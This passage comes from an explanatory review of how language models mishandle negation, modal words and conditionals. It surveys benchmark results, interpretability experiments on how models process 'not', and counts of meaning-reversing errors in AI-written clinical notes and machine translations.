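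Conversion and negating both halves matter most for written text because both change "if" into "only if". "If Ana goes home, the scan is clear" means much the same as "Ana goes home only if the scan is clear." A model that accepts these inferences treats a rule that lets some patients leave as if it also required all the others to stay.

The next table shows error rates for these patterns, first when a model had to answer only "yes" or "no" and then when it could reason step by step. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

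| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 12.8% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 42.7% | 25.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8% | 29.7% |

Models generally handled the steps between "might not" and "not must" correctly, but almost all of them, including the best, accepted both of the invalid "must" and "might" patterns at the bottom of the list. Merging two permissions the way models merged two "mights" can be dangerous. "The patient may take ibuprofen" and "The patient may take naproxen" can both be true while taking the two together is unsafe. But Holliday and colleagues designed their examples around what might be true, not what is allowed, so we can't tell from this test how often models would make the error with permissions.

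The researchers tried replacing "infer" in the question with "deduce" or "conclude" on one pattern, and it made little difference. Asking whether the form of argument was "logically valid" made some models reject more of the fallacies, but some also rejected more of the valid steps.

These error rates are out of date. No one seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models, but scores on these patterns correlated strongly (0.75 to 0.85) with scores on three benchmarks of general ability, mathematics and knowledge. Models have since improved greatly on such benchmarks, so current ones would probably make far fewer of these mistakes. Two tests from the summer of 2026 give more direct evidence, although they use different inferences.

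### "Probably" and the newest tests

The July 2026 benchmark by Hasan and colleagues focuses on the word "probably". It has 14,320 prompts built from 13 inference patterns, ten valid and three invalid. A typical prompt says that someone might be at a party and asks whether it is true that they will probably be there. The researchers varied the names, the activities and the form of the question without changing the logic. They tested 29 models, from a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters to Claude Opus 4.7. For open models, they turned step-by-step reasoning off or down where possible and read only the first word of the answer, so the scores mostly reflect answers given with little or no step-by-step reasoning.

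The three invalid patterns are all ways of overstating a claim. One goes from "might" to "probably", and another from "probably" to "certainly". The third goes from two separate claims, "A is probable" and "B is probable", to "A and B together are probable", which philosophers call conjunctivitis. If two independent events each have a 60% chance, the chance of both is only 36%.

In the table below, "plain" questions ask whether a conclusion holds and contain no negation. The last two columns compare negating the same question with a prefix, as in "Is it incorrect that …?", and with a separate word, as in "Is it not correct that …?"

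| Model | Errors on plain questions, valid step | Errors on plain questions, invalid step | Errors with "incorrect" or "invalid" | Errors with "not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.3% | 2.0% | 8.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.8% | 13.0% | 21.9% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 35.2% | 21.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.9% | 11.3% | 36.8% | 70.2% |

Across all 29 models, accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not", a gap of 18.7 points. The strongest models had much larger gaps, about 61 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 57 for Opus 4.7.

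An error rate of 82.5% on a yes/no question is too high to come from guessing, which would be right about half the time. The more likely explanation is that "Is it not correct that …?" has two meanings. People often use it to ask for agreement, like "Isn't it correct that …?", and then the right answer is the opposite of the one the benchmark expects. Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 84.5% of these questions, compared with 23.5% of the ones with a prefix. If the questions are scored as requests for agreement, Sonnet 4.6 gets about 82% right and Opus 4.7 about 79%. Both models got about 78% right on the questions with the prefix, which have only one meaning. So they seem to have reasoned about equally well in both cases but interpreted the question differently.

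Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, but it doesn't fully explain the results. "Is it not probable that …?" can also be a request for agreement, yet accuracy across all models was 56.5%, about the same as for questions negated with "false" or "incorrect". Accuracy for "Does it not follow that …?" was only 29.2%.

On the plain questions, which give cleaner evidence, Sonnet 4.6 accepted more than a third of the invalid steps, while the much smaller Gemma 4 31B accepted 2%. Changing "might have a clot" to "probably has a clot" gives a clinician a different reason to act. These results suggest that a generally stronger model isn't necessarily safer when it answers without reasoning.

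In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) tested whether models can follow a stated meaning of "necessary" and "possible" instead of a familiar one. Such words work differently in different settings: "the infection must be viral" implies that it is viral, but "staff must wash their hands" doesn't imply that they do. Andrieu and Sileo wrote pairs of formal problems with the same premises and conclusion but different assumptions about how the words work, so the correct answer differed within each pair. When answering directly, four of five recent models did worse than a baseline that used only the stated assumptions.

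One of the models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, went from 4.4% to 88.1% on the same prompts when the researchers turned on its reasoning mode. The direct-answer scores of Hasan and colleagues are therefore not a limit on what their models can do. They are more relevant to systems that use a model without reasoning to save time or money, for example to summarise thousands of records.

### Answers that logicians dispute

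A test of this kind needs an answer key, and for some patterns there is no agreed key. Adding "must" to modus tollens is a good illustration. Suppose a doctor knows that an infection is either bacterial or viral, but not which. The doctor can then say:

- If the infection isn't bacterial, it must be viral.
- It's not the case that it must be viral.

Modus tollens would imply that the infection is bacterial. But the second sentence only means that the doctor can't be sure it's viral, so the conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Logicians still argue about whether modus tollens fails here or whether "must" changes meaning between the two sentences.

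Many of the models that Holliday and colleagues tested accepted this inference. Some of the same models rejected it when the second sentence was "It might not be viral", even though they agreed that "might not" and "not must" are equivalent. Those answers are inconsistent whether or not the inference is valid. A similar inconsistency appeared with "or" in place of "if", even among the GPT-4 models and even with step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers put the related questions to leading models in a single conversation, the answers were still often inconsistent and depended on the order of the questions. A test can therefore use a disputed inference to find real errors if it compares a model's answers with each other instead of with an answer key.

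Models make similar errors with conditionals inside conditionals. Suppose three teams are left in a tournament, with the Lakers far ahead, the Warriors second and the Celtics a distant third. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will, and it is likely that the Warriors won't win. It doesn't follow that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics likely will, because the Warriors would probably win if the Lakers didn't. The models with the best overall scores all accepted this inference when they had to answer directly. Reasoning before answering helped, but most of them still accepted it surprisingly often.

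Models sometimes follow ordinary usage where classical logic departs from it. Under the material conditional of classical logic, "If Ana takes penicillin, she will recover" entails "If Ana takes penicillin and is allergic to it, she will recover." People reject inferences like this, and so did most of the models. A benchmark that used the classical rule as its answer key would have counted these sensible answers as errors.

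The meaning of "or" is also disputed. Most people who hear "You may take ibuprofen or paracetamol" conclude that each drug is allowed, so they can choose. This conclusion doesn't follow in standard modal logic. Many of the models accepted the same kind of inference in sentences with "might", which matches how people talk.

An inference agreed to be a fallacy can still be reasonable in a particular example. Sonnet 4.6 rejected the "conjunctivitis" step 96.5% of the time when it involved two people going to the same event, but only 56.5% of the time when one person would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. If the presentation is at that event, anyone who gives it must also attend. Doing both is then as probable as giving the presentation, so "yes" is a sensible answer.

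But contested items don't account for the low scores across the benchmark. When Hasan and colleagues removed two valid patterns that a competent reasoner could dispute, the number of models above chance on the competence floor stayed at 9. With only the seven least disputable patterns, it was 10.

Handing the logic to a program doesn't fully avoid the problem. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which a model translates a text into formal logic and a solver works out the answer. The translation can lose information that any reader would supply. In one example, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The solver can't derive that Harry gained knowledge, because nothing in the translation states that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. Someone must also choose a meaning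 for each modal word, and logicians disagree about those meanings.

Reviewers can usefully ask whether the output contradicts every reasonable reading of the source or only some. The table applies this test to several of the changes above.

| Source | Output | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The lump might not be cancer. | The lump must be cancer. | Clear inversion |
| Discharge Ana only if the scan is clear. | Discharge Ana even if the scan isn't clear. | Clear inversion |
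| Ana might have a clot. | Ana probably has a clot. | Clear error, but a change of strength |
| Ana may take ibuprofen, and she may take naproxen. | Ana may take ibuprofen and naproxen together. | Clear error if the source permits only one at a time; otherwise an added permission |
| A nurse checked every patient. | One nurse checked all the patients. | Defensible reading, but worth querying |
| Ana may take ibuprofen or paracetamol. | Ana may take ibuprofen, and she may take paracetamol. | Defensible reading |
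| All ten samples are contaminated. | Some of the samples are contaminated. | True in logic, but misleading |

A reviewer who counts defensible readings as inversions will overstate the error rate and ask writers to fix sentences that most readers would accept. But when a source is ambiguous and the difference matters, the reviewer should ask whoever wrote it. In the study by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, judgements split on 38 of 80 items, which suggests that a reviewer's first reading is a poor guide to what the writer meant.

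### Where evidence on written text is thinnest

These studies mostly measure how models answer questions or rate sentences. The closest to a writing test is the study in which models turned ambiguous sentences into formulas, but of the three families in this section, it covers only quantifiers. The questions about conditionals involve a change from "if" to "only if" that could also appear in a careless summary, but no model had to write a summary.

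The evidence is thinnest for modal words that express obligation and permission. The tests by Holliday and colleagues and by Hasan and colleagues use "must", "might" and "probably" to say how likely something is. They don't test whether a model rewriting a safety rule preserves "must not" or turns "need not" into "must not". Cheng and colleagues list conditional and modal logic among the directions for future research, but most of that research would probably use question-and-answer tests too. In a simple writing test, models would summarise contracts and safety manuals full of such rules, and people would compare every "must", "may" and "need not" with the source.

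## Experiments on how models process negation internally

When a model answers as if a "not" weren't there, the word may have had no effect inside the model, or its effect may have been too weak to change the answer. The wrong answer is the same either way, so we can't tell which happened from the error rates in the last two sections. Researchers can find out by experimenting on open-weight models, because they can read and change the numbers inside these models while they run.

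### Switching off parts of a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's information separately. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token, with higher scores meaning higher probabilities.

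Given the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model predicts the next word from its internal state at the final "a". The "not" can only affect the answer if attention heads carry its influence to that position. To find out which heads matter, researchers switch some off and see whether the answer changes. They can also use a method called patching, which replaces a component's output with its output for another prompt, such as the same sentence without "not".

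### A shortcut that outweighs the "not"

Zhou and colleagues wrote 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They compared the scores a model gave to two answers, in this example "frog" and "dog". They used six base models (models without instruction tuning), each with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Affirmative sentences right | Negated sentences right | Sensitivity | Negated sentences right with late attention off |
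|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which "not" moves the model's scores in the right direction, even if it doesn't move them far enough to change the answer. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by 6 points after "indeed" and by 1 point after "not", the model still answers "frog", but the pair counts towards sensitivity. These models have a sensitivity of 95% or more, so they clearly register the "not", although even a tiny shift in the right direction counts.

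Zhou and colleagues argue that the models score near 50% when there are two possible answers because they are biased towards the affirmative answer, not because they are guessing. They tested copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. Accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply early on, then recovered and levelled off, whereas a model that was only guessing would have stayed near 50%.

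The researchers traced much of the bias to attention in the later layers, which seems to link "amphibian" directly to "frog" because the two words often occur together. To switch this attention off, they let the heads at the end of the sentence draw only on that position and the first token, which carries no meaning. The heads already put 64–80% of their attention there, so this is a fairly mild change. Accuracy on negated sentences rose by 8 to 21 points.

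These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers tried every starting layer and picked the best one using the same sentences they measured the gains on. The models still got about a third of the negated sentences wrong, so late attention can't be the whole explanation.

### Suppressing a concept or building its opposite

Zhou and colleagues also asked how a model gets a negated sentence right. The model might raise the scores of animals in general and then lower those of amphibians, which they call suppression. Or it might combine "not" and "amphibian" into a separate representation that raises the scores of words like "mammal", which they call construction.

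They looked for both in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. By layer 4, a simple classifier could use the model's internal state at the negated word to detect almost perfectly whether a "not" came before it. In Llama, which has 32 layers, attention heads around layer 14 then carry the combined information to the end of the sentence. Switching off attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated sentences, while switching it off around layer 17 improved accuracy, so the parts that process the negation and the parts that work against it are only a few layers apart.

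To see what the heads pass on, the researchers used the "logit lens", which converts an internal state into the tokens it promotes. For "not gas" the heads promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" they promoted "America". Another model, gpt-oss-120b, checked the ten most strongly promoted tokens for each sentence and layer. In more than 80% of the examples, it found tokens that fit the negated phrase, which is evidence of construction. In more than 30%, it found words for the negated concept among the tokens pushed down most, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe", which is evidence of suppression.

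So the models seem to do both, and construction seems to matter more. But the 80% figure comes from a lenient test, which needed only one fitting token in any of nine layers. Construction could also cause its own errors in a document, since something that isn't a gas may be a liquid rather than a solid.

### Why newer models repeat their answers

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, from Seoul National University, tests a wider range of questions and more recent models. The researchers built 105,048 question pairs from six existing benchmarks on facts, reasoning and images. A typical pair is "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and other versions use "n't", "never" or "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna screened the questions and rejected 17%, mostly those with "never", which can add a meaning about time.

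The researchers counted repetitions only for questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation.

| Model | Original questions right | Same answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
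| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |

The Llama and OLMo models can't process images, so their figures cover only four of the benchmarks. When models did change their answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

The open models were more likely to repeat their original answer when they had given it a high probability. The models also gave certain answers to negated questions especially often, such as "Paris" for capitals. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, they were more likely to repeat the original answer if it was one of these.

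The researchers then examined four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, starting with cases in which the model had successfully changed its answer. Little information went directly from "not" to the end of the prompt. Most of it seemed to go through other words, especially those specifying the kind of answer wanted, such as "the capital of". At the end of the prompt, "not" changed the model's internal state in much the same way whatever the question was. Subtracting the average change restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3.5 9B, and in Llama it was absent at the layer used to compare the models.

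After that point, attention heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" draw less on the word "Spain". Other heads draw more on "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Some neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, raise the score of a favourite answer such as "Paris". When the researchers reset five heads and 256 neurons to their values for the question without "not", Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in 56% of cases, compared with about 5% when they changed nothing.

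When the model wrongly repeats its answer, the same changes happen but are weaker. One attention head cut the share of its attention on words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. When the researchers artificially strengthened the changes in 606 failures, the model dropped its original answer in 42% of them. Weak suppression therefore explains many of the failures, but strengthening it did not fix most of them.

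It is also unclear why confident answers are harder to change. The researchers found no sign in any of the four models that the heads retrieve "Madrid" more strongly in the cases that fail, which would have been an obvious explanation.

### A training method and its costs

The Seoul researchers used these findings to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which exaggerates the effect that "not" already has. If z(x) stands for the model's scores for the original question and z(x′) for its scores for the negated one, the model learns to produce the scores

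z(x) + β[z(x′) − z(x)]

With β = 1, these are the scores the model already gives to the negated question. The method picks the smallest β, from 1 up to a limit of 20, that makes another answer lead the original one by as much as the original led on the original question. For example, suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 6 points on the original question and by 2 on the negated one. Adding "not" shifted the gap by 4 points. For "Paris" to lead by 6, the gap must shift by 12, so β is 3. A more confident original answer requires a larger correction. A second part of the training penalises any change in how the model answers ordinary questions.

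The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one benchmark of factual questions and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Variety in the table is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within each type of question.

| Training | Answer changed, same benchmark | Answer changed, other benchmarks | Right kind of answer, other benchmarks | Variety, same benchmark | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
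| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 78.0 |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 8.0% | 77.0 |
| Penalising the original answer | 99.9% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 75.2% | 78.0 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 73.6% | 77.4 |

ALiT has the best balance. Fine-tuning on sample answers made the model give the same reply about 92% of the time, and the other two methods often produced the wrong kind of answer. In testing, ALiT lowered general ability by only 0.4 points and made answers slightly less varied.

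However, when the paper splits ALiT's results by whether the original answer was the model's top-ranked one, the rates for the two groups are only 40% and 67%. These are hard to reconcile with the overall rates of 85% and 97%, unless the researchers averaged the two sets of results differently.

A bigger problem is that every negated question in the test requires a new answer, so a model that changed its answer whenever a question contained "not" would get a perfect score. But the answer to "Which city, which is not on the coast, is the capital of Spain?" is Madrid with or without the negated clause. If ALiT makes a model change its answer in cases like this, it could create new errors in documents, and the paper doesn't test for that.

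### Comparing the two accounts

Both papers find that models detect "not", lower the score of the excluded answer and raise the score of an alternative. They disagree about why models still get negation wrong. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to a separate shortcut that overrides a working mechanism, while the Seoul researchers say the mechanism itself is too weak and relies on answers the model already favours.

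The two explanations may partly describe the same thing. If a late attention head keeps retrieving "Madrid" from "Spain", switching it off and seeing the answer improve would suggest a shortcut, while measuring how little its attention fell would suggest weak suppression. Switching off late attention in the cases where the Seoul models repeated their answers would help settle this, but neither paper did so.

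The tasks could also explain part of the disagreement. "Not a gas" leaves few alternatives, so a model can build a useful representation of it, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves so many that a default answer is more useful. The models differed too, since Zhou and colleagues studied base models and the Seoul researchers studied models that had been trained further.

Other experiments suggest that how well models handle negation depends heavily on the task. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether "John visited PlaceA" was true, false or impossible to determine. Qwen3-8B was almost always right, though its accuracy fell to 80% on more natural sentences. By comparison, the Qwen3 base model in the study by Zhou and colleagues got only 56% of negated sentences right. Doan and colleagues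 found that Qwen3-8B separately tracks whether two sentences describe the same event and whether both affirm or both deny it.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied instructions such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to use the word without the instruction, and in 44% when it had been very likely to. In the second group, the instruction cut the word's probability by an average of 90 percentage points when the model obeyed, but only 19 when it didn't. Part of this gap is expected, because a model that uses the word must have given it a fairly high probability. Still, the result fits the weak-suppression account better. In the last few layers, attention pushed against the forbidden word, while the feed-forward networks pushed towards it. Late attention therefore isn't always the cause of the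 error, although Zhou and colleagues had found that switching it off helped a base model from the same Qwen2.5 family.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) also studied forbidden words and found that about 27% of attention heads made the forbidden word more likely, while 30% made it less likely. The same heads can have opposite effects on different sentences. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) switched off a few heads that respond to negation in GPT-2 Small, a much older model. This weakened the model's response to "not" on the paper's own sentences but slightly strengthened it on the xNot360 benchmark.

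### From single facts to documents

The modern models that these researchers examined internally have at most 12 billion parameters. The researchers could test GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 only through their outputs, so we don't know whether those models repeat answers for the same reasons. Most of the prompts ask for a single fact or word, and none of the experiments examines why a model drops a "not" from a summary.

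The closest evidence comes from translation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* examined six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and computed the average difference between their internal states for negated and affirmative sentences. Subtracting this difference while a model translated a negated sentence made it write the affirmative version instead in 75–100% of cases, depending on the model and language. The researchers counted only translations that were in the right language and otherwise kept the content. Weakening one internal signal is therefore enough to produce a fluent translation with the opposite meaning. But the researchers caused these reversals on purpose and didn't study why a model might drop a negation without interference.

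If the link with confidence also holds in documents, reversed sentences would be most common where the source negates something the model would predict. For example, a doctor might record that a patient is not taking aspirin after a heart attack, when most such patients do. Nobody has tested this prediction, but it would be easy to check by having models summarise records with both expected and unexpected negations.

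## Counts of meaning-inverting errors in translations and clinical notes

People have to compare finished texts with their sources to find out how often models reverse the meaning of a sentence. Many researchers have done this, but they usually count reversals within a broader category of errors. One of the few counts of reversals alone comes from clinical notes.

### GPT-4's notes on mock consultations

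Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested prompts for software that turns transcripts of medical consultations into notes. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, nearly all from mock primary care consultations, for a total of 450 notes. GPT-4 wrote the notes in 17 experiments, and clinicians wrote them in the other for comparison.

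Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. Errors that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected were classed as major, and the rest as minor.

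The notes had 12,999 sentences, and 191 of these (1.47%) were hallucinations.

| Type of hallucination | What the note did | Sentences | Share of all note sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Added information that wasn't in the transcript | 82 | 0.63% |
| Negation | Denied a clinically relevant fact | 56 | 0.43% |
| Contextual | Mixed up separate topics | 33 | 0.25% |
| Causality | Gave a cause that the transcript didn't support | 20 | 0.15% |

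There was about one negation error for every eight notes. Omissions were more common, at 3.45% of transcript sentences, but only 17% of omissions were major, compared with 44% of hallucinations.

The negation category doesn't quite match meaning-inverting errors. In one example, a patient reported tiredness and feeling hot, and the note said "No other significant symptoms." This contradicts the patient, but probably because the model left symptoms out rather than because it reversed the meaning of a sentence. A note that dropped a "not" and listed a symptom the patient had denied might count as a fabrication instead. The 0.43% is therefore only a rough estimate of the rate of inversions.

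Asgari and colleagues considered negations, which contradicted what was said in the consultation, the most concerning type of hallucination. Most appeared in the plan, the part of a note that tells colleagues and patients what to do next. Later readers usually have no transcript, so if two statements conflict, they may not be able to tell which is true.

Changes to the prompt made a large difference to the error counts. The table shows four of the experiments, with 25 notes each.

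| Experiment | Main feature | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 5 | Model lists the facts first, then writes the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 8 | Structured prompt with detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 11 | Fixed data format with detailed style rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The style rules in experiments 8 and 11 included an instruction to "include ALL important negations", such as the absence of a fever. The prompts also changed in several other ways, so we can't tell how much this instruction helped. It should reduce omissions, but it also gives the model more chances to write a negation that is false. We can't work out its effect from the hallucination totals, because they don't show how many hallucinations in each experiment were negations.

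Experiment 5 alone produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The 0.43% figure averages over good and bad prompts, so a product that uses a good prompt may make far fewer errors. But the researchers refined their prompts on the same consultations they used to score them, and a drop from four major hallucinations to one, over 25 notes, could easily be chance.

The model was GPT-4-32k-0613, a version from June 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models make the same errors. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product had used the study's first prompts, and the company's senior clinicians made the final decisions on the annotations. The researchers concluded that their best prompts produced fewer errors per note than human writers in an earlier study, who averaged one error and four omissions. That comparison is weak because different people counted the errors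 in the earlier study. In the researchers' own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

### Newer counts from hospitals

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI scribe that listens to real visits and drafts the notes. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They found omissions in 18% of the rated notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%. Accidental inclusions are things someone said during the visit that the scribe recorded wrongly or shouldn't have recorded. In 5.3% of the rated notes, the doctors found an error that they thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

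The survey had no category for reversals, but some of the errors look like them. One draft said "increase dose if symptoms improve", which contradicted the treatment plan. The doctor rated its severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Another draft wrongly told a patient to continue their current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and was rated 5. A third left out a condition, turning an instruction about when to continue a medicine into "take for one month", and was rated 2. Errors like these could be inclusions or hallucinations, depending on what someone said during the visit, so we can't calculate a rate of reversals from the published totals.

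The doctors rated notes from their own visits, typically about four hours later, and relied on memory rather than a transcript. They would probably notice a wrong metformin dose but might not remember whether a patient had denied a minor symptom. In *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospitals, Wang and Wang (2026) cite the 356-note pilot and warn that samples this small "do not estimate universal error rates".

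*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward round records for patients with acute poisoning. GPT-5.1 averaged 2.31 errors per record, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 2.56, and physicians 1.38. Most of the gap between GPT-5.1 and physicians came from omissions (1.45 per record against 0.68). GPT-5.1 also had more inaccuracies (0.62 against 0.42), while fabrications were about equally common in all three groups. The results suggest that newer models still make content errors in clinical records, but they don't show how many are reversals, which would most likely be counted as inaccuracies along with wrong numbers and wrong severity scores.

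### Translation systems before large language models

Researchers have counted negation errors in translation for longer. Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, analysed systems entered in the 2018 and 2019 rounds of an annual news translation competition, covering 17 translation directions. In several directions, human judges gave the best system much lower scores for sentences with negation. The biggest drop was 69%, for Turkish to English, but the percentage exaggerates a small fall, from 0.045 to 0.014 on a standardised scale. For Finnish and Chinese, sentences with negation scored higher than average in most comparisons.

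The researchers then read the translations of negated sentences in five language directions and marked those with an obvious error in meaning related to the negation.

| Translated into English from | Negated sentences | Share with a negation error |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 460 | 17.2% |
| Lithuanian | 164 | 11.0% |
| Russian | 218 | 8.3% |
| German | 281 | 7.5% |
| Finnish | 185 | 2.7% |

They attribute the differences mainly to how each language expresses negation. Turkish inserts a short syllable into the verb, whose form changes with the context. Finnish uses a separate negative verb that is easy to spot, even for someone who doesn't know the language.

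Only some of these errors invert the meaning. In others, the system put the "not" in the wrong place, or kept the negation but mistranslated what it applied to. For example, a German sentence saying that no personal data had been exchanged became "There was no exchange of personnel". Hossain and colleagues note that outright contradictions between a system's output and the human translation were rare, so the inversion rates must be well below the error rates in the table.

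A later study, Al Sharou and Specia's *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (2022), looked only at critical errors, the most serious kind, and sorted them into seven categories. One covers translations that add or remove a negation or reverse the sentiment of a sentence. The others include changes to toxic language, names, numbers and instructions. Al Sharou and Specia took 100 English comments by Wikipedia users, half of them chosen for features that are hard to translate, such as slang and misspellings. Google Translate, Bing and Systran translated the comments into Chinese, Italian and Arabic, and three translators per language marked the critical errors.

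The translators rarely used the negation category. On average, each put 0.67 of the 100 sentences in it for Arabic, 0.33 for Italian and none for Chinese, compared with averages of 16 to 39 for toxic language. In one negation error, a comment asked whether restaurants in Singapore and Indonesia "ALSO not serve pork", but the Arabic version asked whether they also serve it.

### Translations by language models

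Language models do very well on simple sentences. The six open models in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* appeared to have trouble only with negated Chinese sentences, mostly because of how the translations were scored. Each model translated 100 of these sentences into English, and a program that looked for words like "not" counted the negation as lost in 49 of the 600 translations. The researchers read those 49 and found that 44 used a word with a negative meaning, such as "unclear" or "dissatisfied". At most five translations, or less than 1%, therefore reversed the meaning. But the sentences were short, with a single clause and an obvious negation.

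Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) tested stronger models on harder text in *From Outliers to Errors*. They had four models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) translate 1,700 passages from Pali, the ancient language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Step-by-step reasoning was off or at its minimum. Reading all 6,800 translations would have taken too long, so they first measured how far each one was from three published human translations, using an embedding model, which turns a text into numbers that represent its meaning. A panel of three other AI models then judged the 1,203 furthest away.

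The panel found 169 major errors, including 18 errors of negation or polarity. Grok made 13 of the 18. The other three models made a total of five in 5,100 translations, or about one per thousand.

The most common major errors were omissions (52) and mistranslated religious terms (35). Another 22 involved the wrong person or role. Some of these reversed the meaning without adding or removing a "not", so a count limited to negation would miss them. In one passage, the daughters of Māra, a demon who tempts the Buddha, promise to tie up the Buddha and bring him under their father's control. One translation instead has them tell their father, "we will bind you", and "you will be under our control".

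### Reversed rulings and findings

One translation in the study by Hossain and colleagues reversed the meaning of a court ruling. In a Lithuanian news story about a motorcyclist's death, the family's lawyer asks a court to overturn the "verdict of not guilty". The system translated this as a request "for the conviction to be lifted". An English reader would think that the court had convicted someone and that the victim's family wanted to undo it. The paper includes the original sentence, so Lithuanian readers can check the translation. The translation came from a competition, so it's unlikely that anyone relied on it.

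In a more recent paper, *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, researchers asked GPT-4o-mini whether adding dry needling, a treatment with thin needles, to standard physical therapy helps patients with chronic neck pain. According to the guideline, it "provides no added benefit", but the model answered "yes". On questions about guidelines written as ordinary prose, the model was right 56.3% of the time overall, but only 31.6% of the time when the correct answer was "no". Because the model was answering questions rather than writing summaries, it may have misread the guideline or leaned towards "yes".

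Translation errors have also had serious consequences outside tests. Al Sharou and Specia cite a 2017 *Guardian* report that Facebook had translated "good morning" from Arabic into Hebrew as "attack them", which led Israeli police to arrest the Palestinian worker who had posted it. The error did not reverse the meaning, since a greeting has no clear opposite, and it came to light because of the arrest. A reader of the Lithuanian court story would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, so most reversals of this kind probably never become known.

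### Why the counts may be too low

The people who count errors can miss them too. Al Sharou and Specia found that some of their translators read only the translation when it sounded fluent. A sentence with its meaning reversed usually sounds fluent, so translators who skip the source can easily miss the error. The translators also had to name only the first critical error they found in each sentence, so a lost "not" went uncounted if it came after a mistranslated insult.

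The translators mostly agreed on whether a sentence contained a critical error, with an average kappa between 0.71 and 0.83 depending on the language, but not on which sentences had negation errors. The agreement scores for negation errors were all slightly below zero, which means that no two translators ever put the same sentence in that category. A single translator would therefore have produced a different list, though there were too few cases to prove that the translators were careless.

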